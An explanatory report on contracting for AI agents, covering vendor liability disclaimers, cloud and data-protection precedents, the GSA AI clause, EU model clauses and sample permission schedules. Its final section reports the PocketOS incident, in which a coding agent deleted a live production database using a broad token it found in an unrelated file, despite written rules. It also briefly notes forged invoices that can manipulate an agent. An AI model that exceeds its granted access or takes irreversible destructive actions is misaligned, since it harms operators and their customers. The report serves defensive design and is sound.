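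A firm that sells invoice agents may itself buy its model on terms like these. If it promised to refund the whole $1.2 million and the model was at fault, it could recover no more than a year of the fees it paid the model provider, and only after proving a breach. Under the 2025 agreement, a business that built a product on OpenAI's models also had to cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to that product. These terms partly explain why small vendors resist making generous promises to buyers.

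Other technology contracts seem similar. Clifford Chance (2026), in *Agentic AI: The liability gap your contracts may not cover*, considers an agent that wrongly authorises a supplier payment, and finds that disclaimers often free the vendor from liability even when the customer configured the agent correctly. It adds that many contracts exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, which are among the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. The deletion of PocketOS's database is a loss of that kind.

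Anthropic sounds less sure of its legal position when it addresses investors. It filed for a public share offering on October 26, 2026, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, including that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention," according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company also warned that it could face large and unpredictable claims if agents cause harm while acting for users, and that it is uncertain how well its contracts would protect it. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents because investors can sue over an omission, so the warning is weak evidence that such claims are likely. It does suggest that Anthropic's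 lawyers aren't sure the disclaimers will always protect the company.

### What companies have signed

Large customers, at least, can negotiate a vendor's standard terms, but the terms buyers end up with are harder to find. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) describes a search of more than 670 publicly filed contracts for technology services and development signed since the start of 2023. Terms specific to AI rarely appeared in them.

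The search can't show what share of agent purchases include special terms, because listed companies in the United States generally file only the contracts that are material to their business, and many of the 670 may have had nothing to do with AI. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* draws on data from TermScout, a firm that rates technology contracts for fairness, and concludes that AI vendors often allocate risk in their own favour.

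Lawyers who negotiate large deals report more change. Shelkey (2026) leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, he recalls that two years earlier many technology agreements dealt with AI through a generic disclaimer, if at all. Where AI performs critical tasks, he now sees more deals with performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to remedy output that falls short, though vendors still resist some of these terms. Most of those contracts are private, so his account and Bloomberg Law's search could both be right.

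### What the cloud contracts contributed

Vendors took much of their thinking about responsibility from cloud computing. When Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, it couldn't see what customers ran on its machines and didn't want to be responsible for it. It came to describe security as a shared responsibility. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware and the underlying software, and customers protect whatever they store or run there.

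The 2019 breach at Capital One shows how this division works in practice. An intruder got through a firewall the bank had misconfigured on Amazon's cloud and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. Amazon maintained that its own infrastructure had worked as designed. The following year, a US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million.

Shared responsibility works fairly well when investigators can tell whose layer failed, as they could with the firewall. This is harder to tell with agents. If the duplicate payments came from a vendor's update interacting with unusual data from the buyer, a rule that makes each party responsible for its own layer doesn't settle who pays.

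Cloud firms also made *service credits* familiar, which are discounts on a later bill when a service misses its target. Amazon introduced them for its storage service in 2007, with a credit of 10% of the month's charges if availability fell below 99.9%, and 25% if it fell below 99%. The credit was normally the customer's only remedy for an outage. This limit made sense because a hobbyist and a bank might pay the same price for the same storage, and Amazon could not know what an hour's outage would cost either of them.

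A credit of this type is wrong for an agent because it compensates for downtime, not for harm the agent does while running. The company in the invented case would have been far better off if the agent had crashed. It pays $20,000 a month, so a 10% credit would be worth $2,000, but it wouldn't get the credit because the agent was available all weekend.

Data protection law produced a more useful precedent, the *data-processing addendum*. Since 1995 EU law has required a contract between an organisation that decides how to use personal data and a firm that processes the data for it. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, that contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, help the customer answer people's requests about their data, delete or return the data when the service ends,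 and allow audits. Regulators can fine both sides for a breach, so cloud firms found it easier to publish one addendum for all their customers than to negotiate thousands. OpenAI (2025) incorporates such an addendum into its services agreement, and Anthropic does the same in its commercial terms.

Two parts of Article 28 resemble what a buyer of agents wants. The documented instructions limit what a processor may do with data, roughly as a permission schedule limits what an agent may do. The compulsory flow-down requires a processor that passes data to another firm to impose the same data protection duties on that firm, and the processor remains fully liable to the customer if the other firm breaks them. An invoice vendor that sends suppliers' personal details to a model provider will often have to accept these terms already, at least for EU customers. But the addendum covers only personal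 data. Paying a wholesaler twice isn't in itself a data protection failure, so the company can't use the addendum to recover its $1.2 million.

Banks obtained the strongest terms, with their regulators' backing. A European bank may hire outside firms but stays responsible to its supervisor for the work, and supervisors wanted to be able to inspect those firms. Cloud providers served thousands of customers from the same data centres and preferred to hand out an independent auditor's report, but they agreed to inspections because they wanted the banks' business. In 2013, for example, the Dutch central bank allowed the institutions it supervised to use Amazon's cloud after Amazon accepted the central bank's right to examine the service.

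The EU later put such terms into the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Under Article 30, their contracts for technology services must describe the service and its quality, provide for the return of data when the contract ends, and oblige the provider to help with an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets, require notice of anything that could materially affect the service, and give the customer and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. Such a contract must also provide a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the customer moves elsewhere.

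An ordinary business gets much less. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers could ask once a year for its latest security audit reports. Such reports describe a provider's controls in general and are unlikely to explain why one customer's agent paid 300 bills twice.

Customers couldn't lawfully buy without the data-processing addendum and the DORA terms, so a vendor that refused them would have lost the whole market, or at least all the banks. No comparable law requires a manufacturer to obtain a right to inspect its invoice agent, so it has to bargain for one.

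### Buying an agent as an outsourced service

Companies have long hired outside firms to run their payroll, customer service or accounts payable, which lawyers call business process outsourcing. The customer doesn't control the people who do the work but depends on the result, so the contracts describe the work in detail, set standards for it and let the customer check that they are met. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) proposes these contracts as the starting point for buying agents that perform a specific function.

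Under this approach, the vendor sells the completed task, with access to software only as the means. The contract contains a permission schedule. The vendor promises that the agent's work will meet the professional standard of the vendor's industry, as if people had done it. The vendor also warrants that the agent will stay within its authority, and covers third parties' claims if it doesn't. The exceptions are the buyer's misconfiguration, faulty data, and actions that the buyer's staff explicitly approved.

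In the invented case, the promise to work to a professional standard would help the buyer most. The payments were errors made within the agent's authority, so a warranty that the agent will stay within its authority wouldn't cover them. But a vendor that had accepted the standard of a competent accounts department would find it hard to defend paying 300 bills twice in one weekend.

Mayer Brown would also replace availability targets with measures of results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly against the purchase order. This is an improvement, but an agent can meet a percentage target and still make serious errors. If it handled 30,000 invoices in the measurement period, it could make 300 duplicate payments, exactly 1%, and the vendor would still have met its target. A buyer would be wise to add a separate standard for the errors it fears most.

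Vendors reply that they can't price the actions of a system whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Mayer Brown reports that some won't even warrant that an AI product matches its documentation, arguing that AI is probabilistic. That refusal is hard to accept, because OpenAI, which sells some of the most widely used models, gave this warranty in 2025. Vendors also can't predict every sentence or image their models will produce, but in 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI output. They limited their risk by attaching conditions, and they could do the same with a promise about actions.

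A better version of the vendors' argument concerns errors that affect many customers at once. A clerk's misreading of an invoice at an outsourcing firm usually affects one customer, while a faulty update can reach every customer over the same weekend. If 100 companies had the same agent on the same terms, and each lost $1.2 million, the vendor would face claims of $120 million against annual fees of $24 million. Few small vendors could survive that, and a bankrupt vendor's promise isn't worth much to the buyer.

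Even without such a catastrophe, the protection costs the vendor money. If each customer had a failure of this size once in ten years, the average cost would be $120,000 a year per customer, or half the fee, before any refunds from suppliers. A buyer that wants outsourcing terms at a software price is asking the vendor to insure it for free. But a vendor that sees how its agent performs for all its customers can estimate how often such failures happen far better than any single buyer can.

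The vendors' other reply is that they don't control how customers set up the agent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) lend this some support in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They say developers don't know how people will use their models, and users may not know about flaws found further up the supply chain. Suppliers cause some of that ignorance by withholding what they know about risks for commercial reasons. Other risks arise only when several firms' technologies are combined, so nobody could have passed on a warning. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep the user primarily responsible to regulators, but would also take account of each supplier's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

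The strength of this reply depends on the product. Mayer Brown distinguishes general-purpose toolkits, which companies use to build and direct their own agents, from finished products that the customer can barely adjust. A toolkit maker can reasonably argue for ordinary software terms. The vendor in the invented case can't justify them on this ground, because it sold a finished invoice agent and chose when to release the update. The exceptions for misconfiguration and bad data would already protect it from the buyer's mistakes.

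Bargaining power will often matter more than these arguments. Clifford Chance thinks buyers may be able to get better warranties, indemnities and liability caps for high-value or custom-built agents, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. It expects vendors to offer better terms as adoption grows, much as they did with hosted software. Buyers who can't wait can limit the agent's authority instead.

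The company in the invented case pays $240,000 a year, so it is probably too small a customer to replace the vendor's contract, but it may be able to add a page to it. Mayer Brown says a vendor may be more willing to warrant that its agent will stay within limits that the buyer has defined well. A vendor that would never warrant the agent's judgment might therefore warrant that no payment will exceed $10,000 or go to an unapproved supplier, because ordinary code can check both before any money moves. It can also check whether the company has already paid an invoice.

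## Model clauses written for buyers

A company that wants to add a page of terms to its vendor's contract can copy model clauses for buying AI that governments and lawyers' groups have published. A model clause binds a vendor only once the vendor signs a contract containing it. But some public buyers have to use one, so a vendor that wants their business has little choice but to accept it.

Most of these clauses deal with what happens to the buyer's data and how well the AI performs. Few deal with the AI's actions, and none would settle who pays for $1.2 million of duplicate payments.

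### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can buy through. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, went through two drafts in 2026 before GSA adopted it that autumn.

GSA released the first draft on March 6. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that GSA did this while updating its Schedule contracts, a large catalogue of commercial products, rather than through formal rulemaking. Firms had very little time to comment.

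GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered all contracts for AI capabilities. It would have banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. It would also have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not have refused to produce an output because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor wouldn't have had to retrain its model, but it couldn't have relied on its usage policy to turn down a lawful task.

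The March draft did cover agents. It required contractors to give the government a means of human oversight and intervention, and a summary of the steps in any "agentic processes". It also counted an action by the AI system as a "data output" and gave the government ownership of all data outputs. For an agent that pays invoices, the ownership rule would have settled who owned the record of a payment, but not whether the agent should have made the payment.

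GSA published a second draft in June and took comments until August 3, according to its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA narrowed the clause's title to safeguarding data within large language models, and the clause now applied only where such a model would process government data. GSA exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors, and purchases in which the model was incidental.

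GSA had also added protections for contractors. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exemption for trade secrets, a cap on one kind of liability, and a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed a narrower licence but still wanted a clearer scope and time to phase the clause in. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule.

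GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an "agentic system" or a similar product, if the model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause would almost certainly cover a federal agency's purchase of an invoice agent, since invoices addressed to the agency are government data.

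The clause is "self-deleting", meaning that it drops out of a contract when its conditions aren't met. This happens when a contractor uses AI only in its internal systems, so the clause generally would not apply to a contractor that uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, notes that the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, can still decide otherwise.

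### Its legal force

The clause is a *class deviation*, a standing departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. In practice, it is agency policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation, and GSA has promised another round of public comment before issuing any such regulation. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo it uses for such changes, allows contracting staff to use new wording immediately. They have had to use this clause since October 19, 2026. Contracting officers may also seek to add it to existing contracts, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts in a November 6 update.

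None of this binds a vendor selling to a private company. But a vendor that has accepted the clause for federal customers will find it awkward to tell a manufacturer that such terms are impossible, though it can still say the manufacturer isn't paying enough for them. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends borrowing the clause's structure for private renewals without assuming the buyer has GSA's bargaining power, which seems about right.

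### Precedence over the vendor's terms

Private buyers should probably copy the clause's rule on conflicts first. A federal contract consists of several documents, and an order of precedence determines which one prevails when they conflict. GSA's June draft placed the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, which is at the top of that order. The final version takes precedence over any of the contractor's conflicting policies, terms of service or other commercial agreements. This expressly includes *click-wrap* terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button, and *browse-wrap* terms, which supposedly bind anyone who uses a website.

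A rule like GSA's would stop online terms, such as OpenAI's service terms, from overriding the contract a buyer negotiated, even if an employee clicked "accept" on a new version during an update.

However, the precedence rule helps only when terms conflict. Suppose an agency signs GSA's clause along with a vendor's standard term making the customer responsible for everything its agent does. Both can apply, because a clause about safeguarding data doesn't contradict a term about who is responsible for a mistaken payment. A private buyer that copies only GSA's clause could have excellent control over its data and still bear the whole loss from the duplicate payments. For the precedence rule to help with that loss, the buyer also needs its own clause on the agent's actions.

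Contractors object to the rule for a different reason. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, writing on behalf of firms that sell to the government, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft would override even the terms a contractor had negotiated with its model provider. Strictly, the government's contract can't change a contractor's agreement with OpenAI or Google, because the model provider never signed the government's contract, so the contractor owes the government more than the provider owes the contractor. The coalition wanted the rule to cover only the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data, and wanted a safe harbour for contractors whose model provider refused to cooperate.

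GSA kept the rule, which was probably the right decision for a buyer. An agency has even less ability than its contractor to change what a model provider will accept, and the contractor at least chose the provider.

### The flow-down rule

The harder question is how far down the supply chain the clause should go. GSA gave a different answer in each version.

In March GSA made the contractor responsible for its service providers' compliance with the clause, whether or not they were subcontractors. In June it divided the supply chain into four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that the requirements would have reached firms with no part in the main contract. A contractor could show that it had fulfilled its responsibility either by writing the relevant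 duties into its contracts with these firms or by obtaining a statement from someone with authority at each firm that the firm had met them.

The coalition argued that neither would work. It said major model providers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't issue statements of compliance for individual contracts. Most contractors only use or integrate someone else's model. They can't inspect its internal workings, can't stop its developer from reviewing content, and may learn from the release notes that it has changed. BSA, which represents large software companies, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models, arguing that other service providers probably couldn't comply.

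This objection has considerable merit, especially for small firms. An integrator with a dozen staff can't make Google accept its terms. But model providers already accept some duties passed down from a customer's customer in their data-processing addenda, so the claim that they won't is too strong. If enough federal contractors have to ask for the same terms, a standard page for GSA's clause may follow.

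The coalition also suggested that GSA itself negotiate government terms with the leading model providers and publish a list of those that had agreed. GSA was already dealing with them directly, and in August 2025 it announced government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their AI products. Such a list would spare hundreds of contractors from negotiating the same terms with the same few companies.

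GSA didn't adopt the list, but it changed the rule considerably. The final clause drops the four roles. Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data as part of the product. A firm counts as a subcontractor only if it handles that data. Nvidia had asked for roughly this when its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

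For an invoice agent, whether the clause covers the model's developer depends on where the model runs. If the vendor sends each invoice to a model on the provider's servers, the provider handles government data and the clause must cover the provider. If the vendor downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never sees an invoice and is probably outside the rule. Contractors also needn't pass down the requirements on foreign ownership and control for open-source components, or for models whose code and training data are public along with the model itself. Models released with only their weights public (the numbers that training produces) don't qualify, and these include most of the well-known "open" models.

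GSA also softened what the contractor owes:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and overseeing suppliers | Due diligence | Best efforts to conduct due diligence |
| Breaches the contractor must report | Any known non-adherence | Material violations |
| Truthfulness of the model | The model "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts to design it to put accuracy first |
| Contractor's own material | Protected if it existed before the contract | Also protected if developed independently of the contract |

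The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. But if the contractor tried hard to vet a model provider that still fell short, the government may struggle to show that the contractor broke its promise on oversight. The industry's objections therefore moved some of the risk back to the buyer. Accepting that risk may be reasonable if vendors would not bid otherwise, but a private buyer copying the clause should know that it includes this compromise.

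Not every change favoured contractors. The June version let the government suspend use of a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final text lets it suspend use at any time.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected mostly relieved reactions. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, on GSA's removal of most of its "unbiased AI principles", which contractors had found impossible to test. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less happy that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody knows what that means. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, thought several provisions could still keep companies out of the federal market.

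GSA has added protection for "government usage context", meaning records created by the government's use of the model that show how the government works or what its priorities are, even if no single record would reveal this. Tillipman had proposed a similar test in July. The addition is particularly relevant to agents, which leave far more of these records than chatbots do. A year of one agent's searches and payments could show which suppliers an agency was testing, and for what. A private company has the same reason to want this protection from a vendor that also serves its competitors.

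### The EU clauses and their blank annexes

The European Union's model clauses for public purchases of AI began as standard terms for buying algorithms, which the city of Amsterdam wrote a few years before ChatGPT existed. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission adapted them for the EU in 2023, then revised them in February 2025 to match the final AI Act. One version covers systems that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and a "light" version covers other systems. Both are voluntary.

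Paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a town hall buying an invoice agent would start with the light version of the clauses. It would attach them to an ordinary purchase contract, because the clauses don't cover payment, acceptance, governing law or general liability. Much like the Act, they treat AI as a product with an intended purpose, and they have no special rules for products that take actions. A public buyer can describe an agent's permitted actions as part of its intended purpose, but must do so on its own initiative.

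Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, has criticised the clauses for leaving the substantive requirements to blank annexes. A public buyer without much technical expertise has to fill these in, and the obvious place to get help is the vendor, which would then more or less write the standard it has to meet.

The text of the high-risk version largely supports him. The supplier must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the parties record the actual levels in an annex. The supplier must also build in measures for human oversight, which another annex describes. The intended purpose, the data sets and the security measures also go in annexes. If a town hall signed the clauses with these annexes blank and its agent then made 300 duplicate payments, it would have little more than the word "appropriate" to rely on in a dispute with the supplier.

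However, the main text includes some duties that apply even if nobody fills in an annex. The supplier must keep records of events, let the buyer audit its compliance, help explain how the system reached a decision about an individual, and make it possible for a person to interrupt the system.

Model clauses also probably cannot avoid blanks altogether. Nobody drafting for every public body in Europe can know that one buyer's agent should stop at $10,000, and even a permission schedule is a blank annex until someone writes in the limits. The lack of defaults is a better reason to criticize the clauses. They could, for instance, have barred an agent from doing anything irreversible unless the annex allows it. An empty annex would then protect the buyer, and the vendor would have a reason to help fill it in properly.

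### Other templates and guidance

The Society for Computers and Law, a UK association of technology lawyers, published sample AI clauses in 2024. The clauses are not binding, and lawyers on either side can choose from and adapt them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has model clauses for federal agencies. These clauses distinguish between a supplier that uses AI while doing other work and one that sells an AI system. That distinction is useful to private companies too, since an accounting firm may start using an agent on a client's invoices without selling the client any software.

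In 2025, GitLaw, a legal software company, and Paid, which makes billing software for firms that sell agents, released a free contract template specifically for agents, called the Agentic MSA. (An MSA, or master services agreement, contains the general terms for a series of orders.) The template is mainly for sellers, and treats the agent as a tool whose use the customer must oversee. A buyer that receives it should read it as the vendor's opening offer, even though it looks like a neutral standard.

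The EU may add more model clauses, because Article 25 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary terms between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components. These terms would help with the relationship between vendor and model provider, where GSA had trouble, but only for high-risk systems.

Singapore's January 2026 framework for agents is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy them. It covers what an agent may do in more depth than any of the model clauses. It advises organisations to limit each agent's tools and access, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, monitor what agents do, and have a way to take a faulty agent offline. It supplies no wording for contracts with outside firms.

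### Where the gaps are

| | GSA clause | EU clauses, high-risk version | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Rules on data; a means of human intervention in the March draft | An intended purpose, which the parties describe in an annex | Limits on tools and access, with human approval for risky actions |
| Logs | A summary of the agent's steps in the March draft | Automatic records of events | Monitoring and logging |
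| Reversal | Suspension only | Interruption only | Taking the agent offline |
| Notice | Material violations and certain harmful changes | Failures to comply with the clauses | Advice on internal monitoring, with no duty on the vendor |
| Liability | Some costs of removing a system | Certain claims about data sets | None |

The most obvious gap is in reversing what an agent has already done. All three provide some way to stop an agent, but none requires the vendor to restore the buyer's records or help recover money the agent has paid to suppliers. A buyer that wants either will have to write that clause itself.

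The gap in liability is partly deliberate. The EU clauses leave the subject to the main contract. Federal contracts for commercial products normally include a separate standard clause. Under that clause, the contractor warrants that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract but is generally not liable for consequential damages, the further losses a defect causes. A private company that copies only GSA's AI clause doesn't get that warranty, and its vendor's standard terms may well disclaim it.

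Singapore's guidance has the best material on permissions but the least legal force of the documents discussed here. Its advice to require approval for irreversible actions is addressed to the organisation using the agent, so a vendor can't breach it. To make the advice a contract term, the buyer has to decide which actions count as irreversible. A bank transfer is hard to reverse at any amount, so a literal version of the term would send every invoice to a person for approval, which the company bought the agent to avoid.

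## Setting and changing what the agent may do

A company that lets its agent pay suppliers has accepted some actions that are hard to reverse. It should state in the permission schedule which of these actions the agent may take, and how many it may take before a person reviews them. In the invented case, the schedule requires only that the supplier be approved and the invoice be no more than $10,000.

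### A sample schedule

A fuller schedule for the same agent could fit on one page:

| Subject | What the agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | Read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders, supplier list and payment history, and nothing else | A login of the agent's own, with access only to these |
| Drafting and sending | Draft ledger entries, and send queries to the supplier addresses on file | The accounting and email systems |
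| Payment | Pay approved suppliers, at the bank details on file, once per invoice | A payment service that checks the supplier list and the payment history |
| Limits | Pay up to $10,000 per invoice and $150,000 per day | The payment service or the bank |
| Approval gates | Proceed only with the accounts manager's approval on larger invoices, first payments to a supplier or to new bank details, and anything not listed here | The payment service and the other systems, which hold the action |
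| Prohibited actions | Never delete records, edit supplier details or logs, change its own permissions, or use a credential issued to someone else | A login without these powers, and no other credentials within reach |
| Duration | Act for 12 months, with credentials that expire daily | The service that issues the credentials |
| Revocation | Stop when the finance director, the accounts manager or the IT manager on call withdraws its authority, at any hour and without the vendor's consent | Any of the three can disable the login |

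Bristows recommends matching the level of authorisation to the consequence of the action, because so much of the risk depends on the type of action. The sample bans deletion outright, since an invoice agent has no obvious need to delete anything.

Reading carries a risk too, because a forged invoice can manipulate an agent that reads it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, separates information that may influence a decision from information that has authority to permit one. The agent can learn from an invoice how much the supplier wants, but the invoice has no authority to change where the money goes, so the sample has the agent pay to the bank details on file.

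The rule for anything not listed matters because nobody knows the agent's plan in advance. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to the same goal can need different permissions. For example, an agent with permission to read invoices might upload a badly scanned one to an outside website that converts images to text, and so disclose a supplier's bank details. The goal would be legitimate, but nobody would have agreed to the disclosure.

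In the invented case, the $10,000 limit per invoice stopped none of the 300 payments, because every duplicate was for an ordinary-sized bill. A daily limit of $150,000 would have stopped the agent partway through Saturday and again on Sunday, limiting the total to $300,000 instead of $1.2 million. That is still more than the company pays the vendor in a year, but it is about 75 payments, few enough for someone to chase by phone.

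A daily limit only works this well if it is close to what the company pays on a normal day. A company that pays most of its suppliers at the end of the month would need a higher limit then, and a fault on that day would cost more. The limit could also vary by day of the week. Few suppliers expect money on a Sunday, so a weekend limit of zero would have caused almost no disruption, and the first duplicates would have gone out on Monday, when staff were at work to notice them.

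The condition "once per invoice" would have blocked all 300 payments, provided that the check still worked after the vendor's update. The check should therefore run in the payment service or at the bank, where an update to the agent can't break it. If a payment's confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through and may send it again. Payment services commonly handle this by giving each payment a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. The reference has to be built from the invoice itself, for instance from the supplier's name and the invoice number. If the agent generates a fresh reference every time it believes it has a new invoice, the service will treat all 300 as new payments.

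The daily limit can also fail if the service adds payments to the day's total only as they clear. If an agent sends 300 payments at once, all 300 may get through. Bounded Agents, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a running budget for each session, but its guarantee depends on deciding requests one at a time. The schedule should count a payment towards the limit when the agent requests it.

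### Why an instruction is not a limit

A vendor may offer to write the limits into the agent's prompt, since that takes only a few minutes. The agent will probably follow them most of the time. But it can misinterpret an instruction, or text in a forged invoice can cause it to ignore one, and then nothing else prevents an unauthorized payment.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that plain language lets people without technical training set an agent's permissions, and that it can express conditions that formal rules can't. They conclude, though, that it isn't reliable enough to be the only policy, because phrases such as "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. In their example of an agent booking a holiday, the user could paste credit card details into the prompt and add a budget. South and colleagues would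 instead have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit, so that the budget holds even if the model makes a mistake.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as the files, accounts and programs the agent can reach. Ordinary software enforces resource limits well because it can check a request against a list. They would therefore build on resource limits and use a language model to help write them. For example, a user might ask for access to everything about one project except the financial folders. The model turns this into a list of folders, the user corrects the list, and software enforces it. The user's correction is probably the weak point, since a tired user can miss a folder that the model left out.

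For the invoice agent, "pay no more than $10,000" is easy to convert into a rule of this kind, but "don't pay suspicious invoices" is not. The company can keep the second instruction in the prompt, where it may help, but shouldn't count it as a control.

Enforcing the schedule also requires giving the agent its own identity. Many agents log in as the employee they work for, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation. If the invoice agent uses the accounts manager's login, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, and the company can't shut out the agent without shutting out the manager. Under delegation, the agent instead presents a token (a digital pass) that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it.

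South and colleagues describe how this could work using OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons. The person proves who they are to an identity provider and registers the agent there, then signs a delegation token that refers to both identities. The token specifies the scope of the authority, when it expires, and where a service can check whether anyone has revoked it. A bank would verify all of this before acting on a request to move money.

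The existing standards don't fit agents without such additions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one program is requesting access to one service. But an agent may work when nobody is there to consent, and may hand part of the job to another agent. Companies that use the standard unchanged tend to either let the agent reuse an employee's token or give it a broad key that never expires. In both cases, nobody can later show who did what. The review describes a better arrangement in which a vault holds the real credentials and the agent has only a reference to them. The vault either makes the call itself or issues a token that works only for that call.

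An approval can go through the same kind of intermediary. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a person approves an exact description of an operation, and the custodian of the credentials carries out only that operation. This helps with outdated approvals. If the accounts manager approves a payment on Friday and the supplier's bank details change on Sunday, the payment no longer matches the approval and the manager has to review it again.

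Much of this is still research, and a buyer's bank may not accept delegation tokens. Zhou and Zhang note that the emerging industry standards cover authentication and broad scopes, while the finer controls come from academic systems. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to identify, line by line, which limits in the schedule hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. If a limit wouldn't hold, the buyer can add an approval gate or withhold the permission. Buddle Findlay makes the more general point that technical and contractual limits need to work together. The contract can include a sentence requiring the vendor to enforce the schedule by means that don't rely on the model's compliance.

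### The PocketOS deletion

The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows what can happen when an agent's actual limits are looser than the written ones. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It found the token it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane hadn't realised that it also allowed every operation in Railway's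 programming interface (API), including deleting live data. Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

The volume held the live database. According to Crane, its backups were on the same volume, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

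On Monday, April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. In Railway's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

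Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so that each one was in effect a master key. But Abdelwahab lists three levels of access, from a whole account down to a single project or environment, and a separate route for outside apps with permissions that the user grants one by one. PocketOS's token had the widest access, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's own screens made that level the easiest to choose. Railway's list is specific enough to believe, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Crane wanted a token limited to one kind of operation. If PocketOS needed the token for the domains of its live service, even a narrower project token may have allowed the agent to delete the live data.

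The deletion was also immediate by design. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but no time to undo one made through its API. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to API deletions, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

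PocketOS already had written rules for the agent, and they didn't help. The agent afterwards quoted one it had broken, a ban on destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a disk. A list of prohibited actions should describe effects, such as the loss of data, because an agent can usually find another command. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing." A ban in the contract with Cursor's maker might have given PocketOS a claim, but the vendor would have replied that PocketOS left a powerful credential where the agent could find it.

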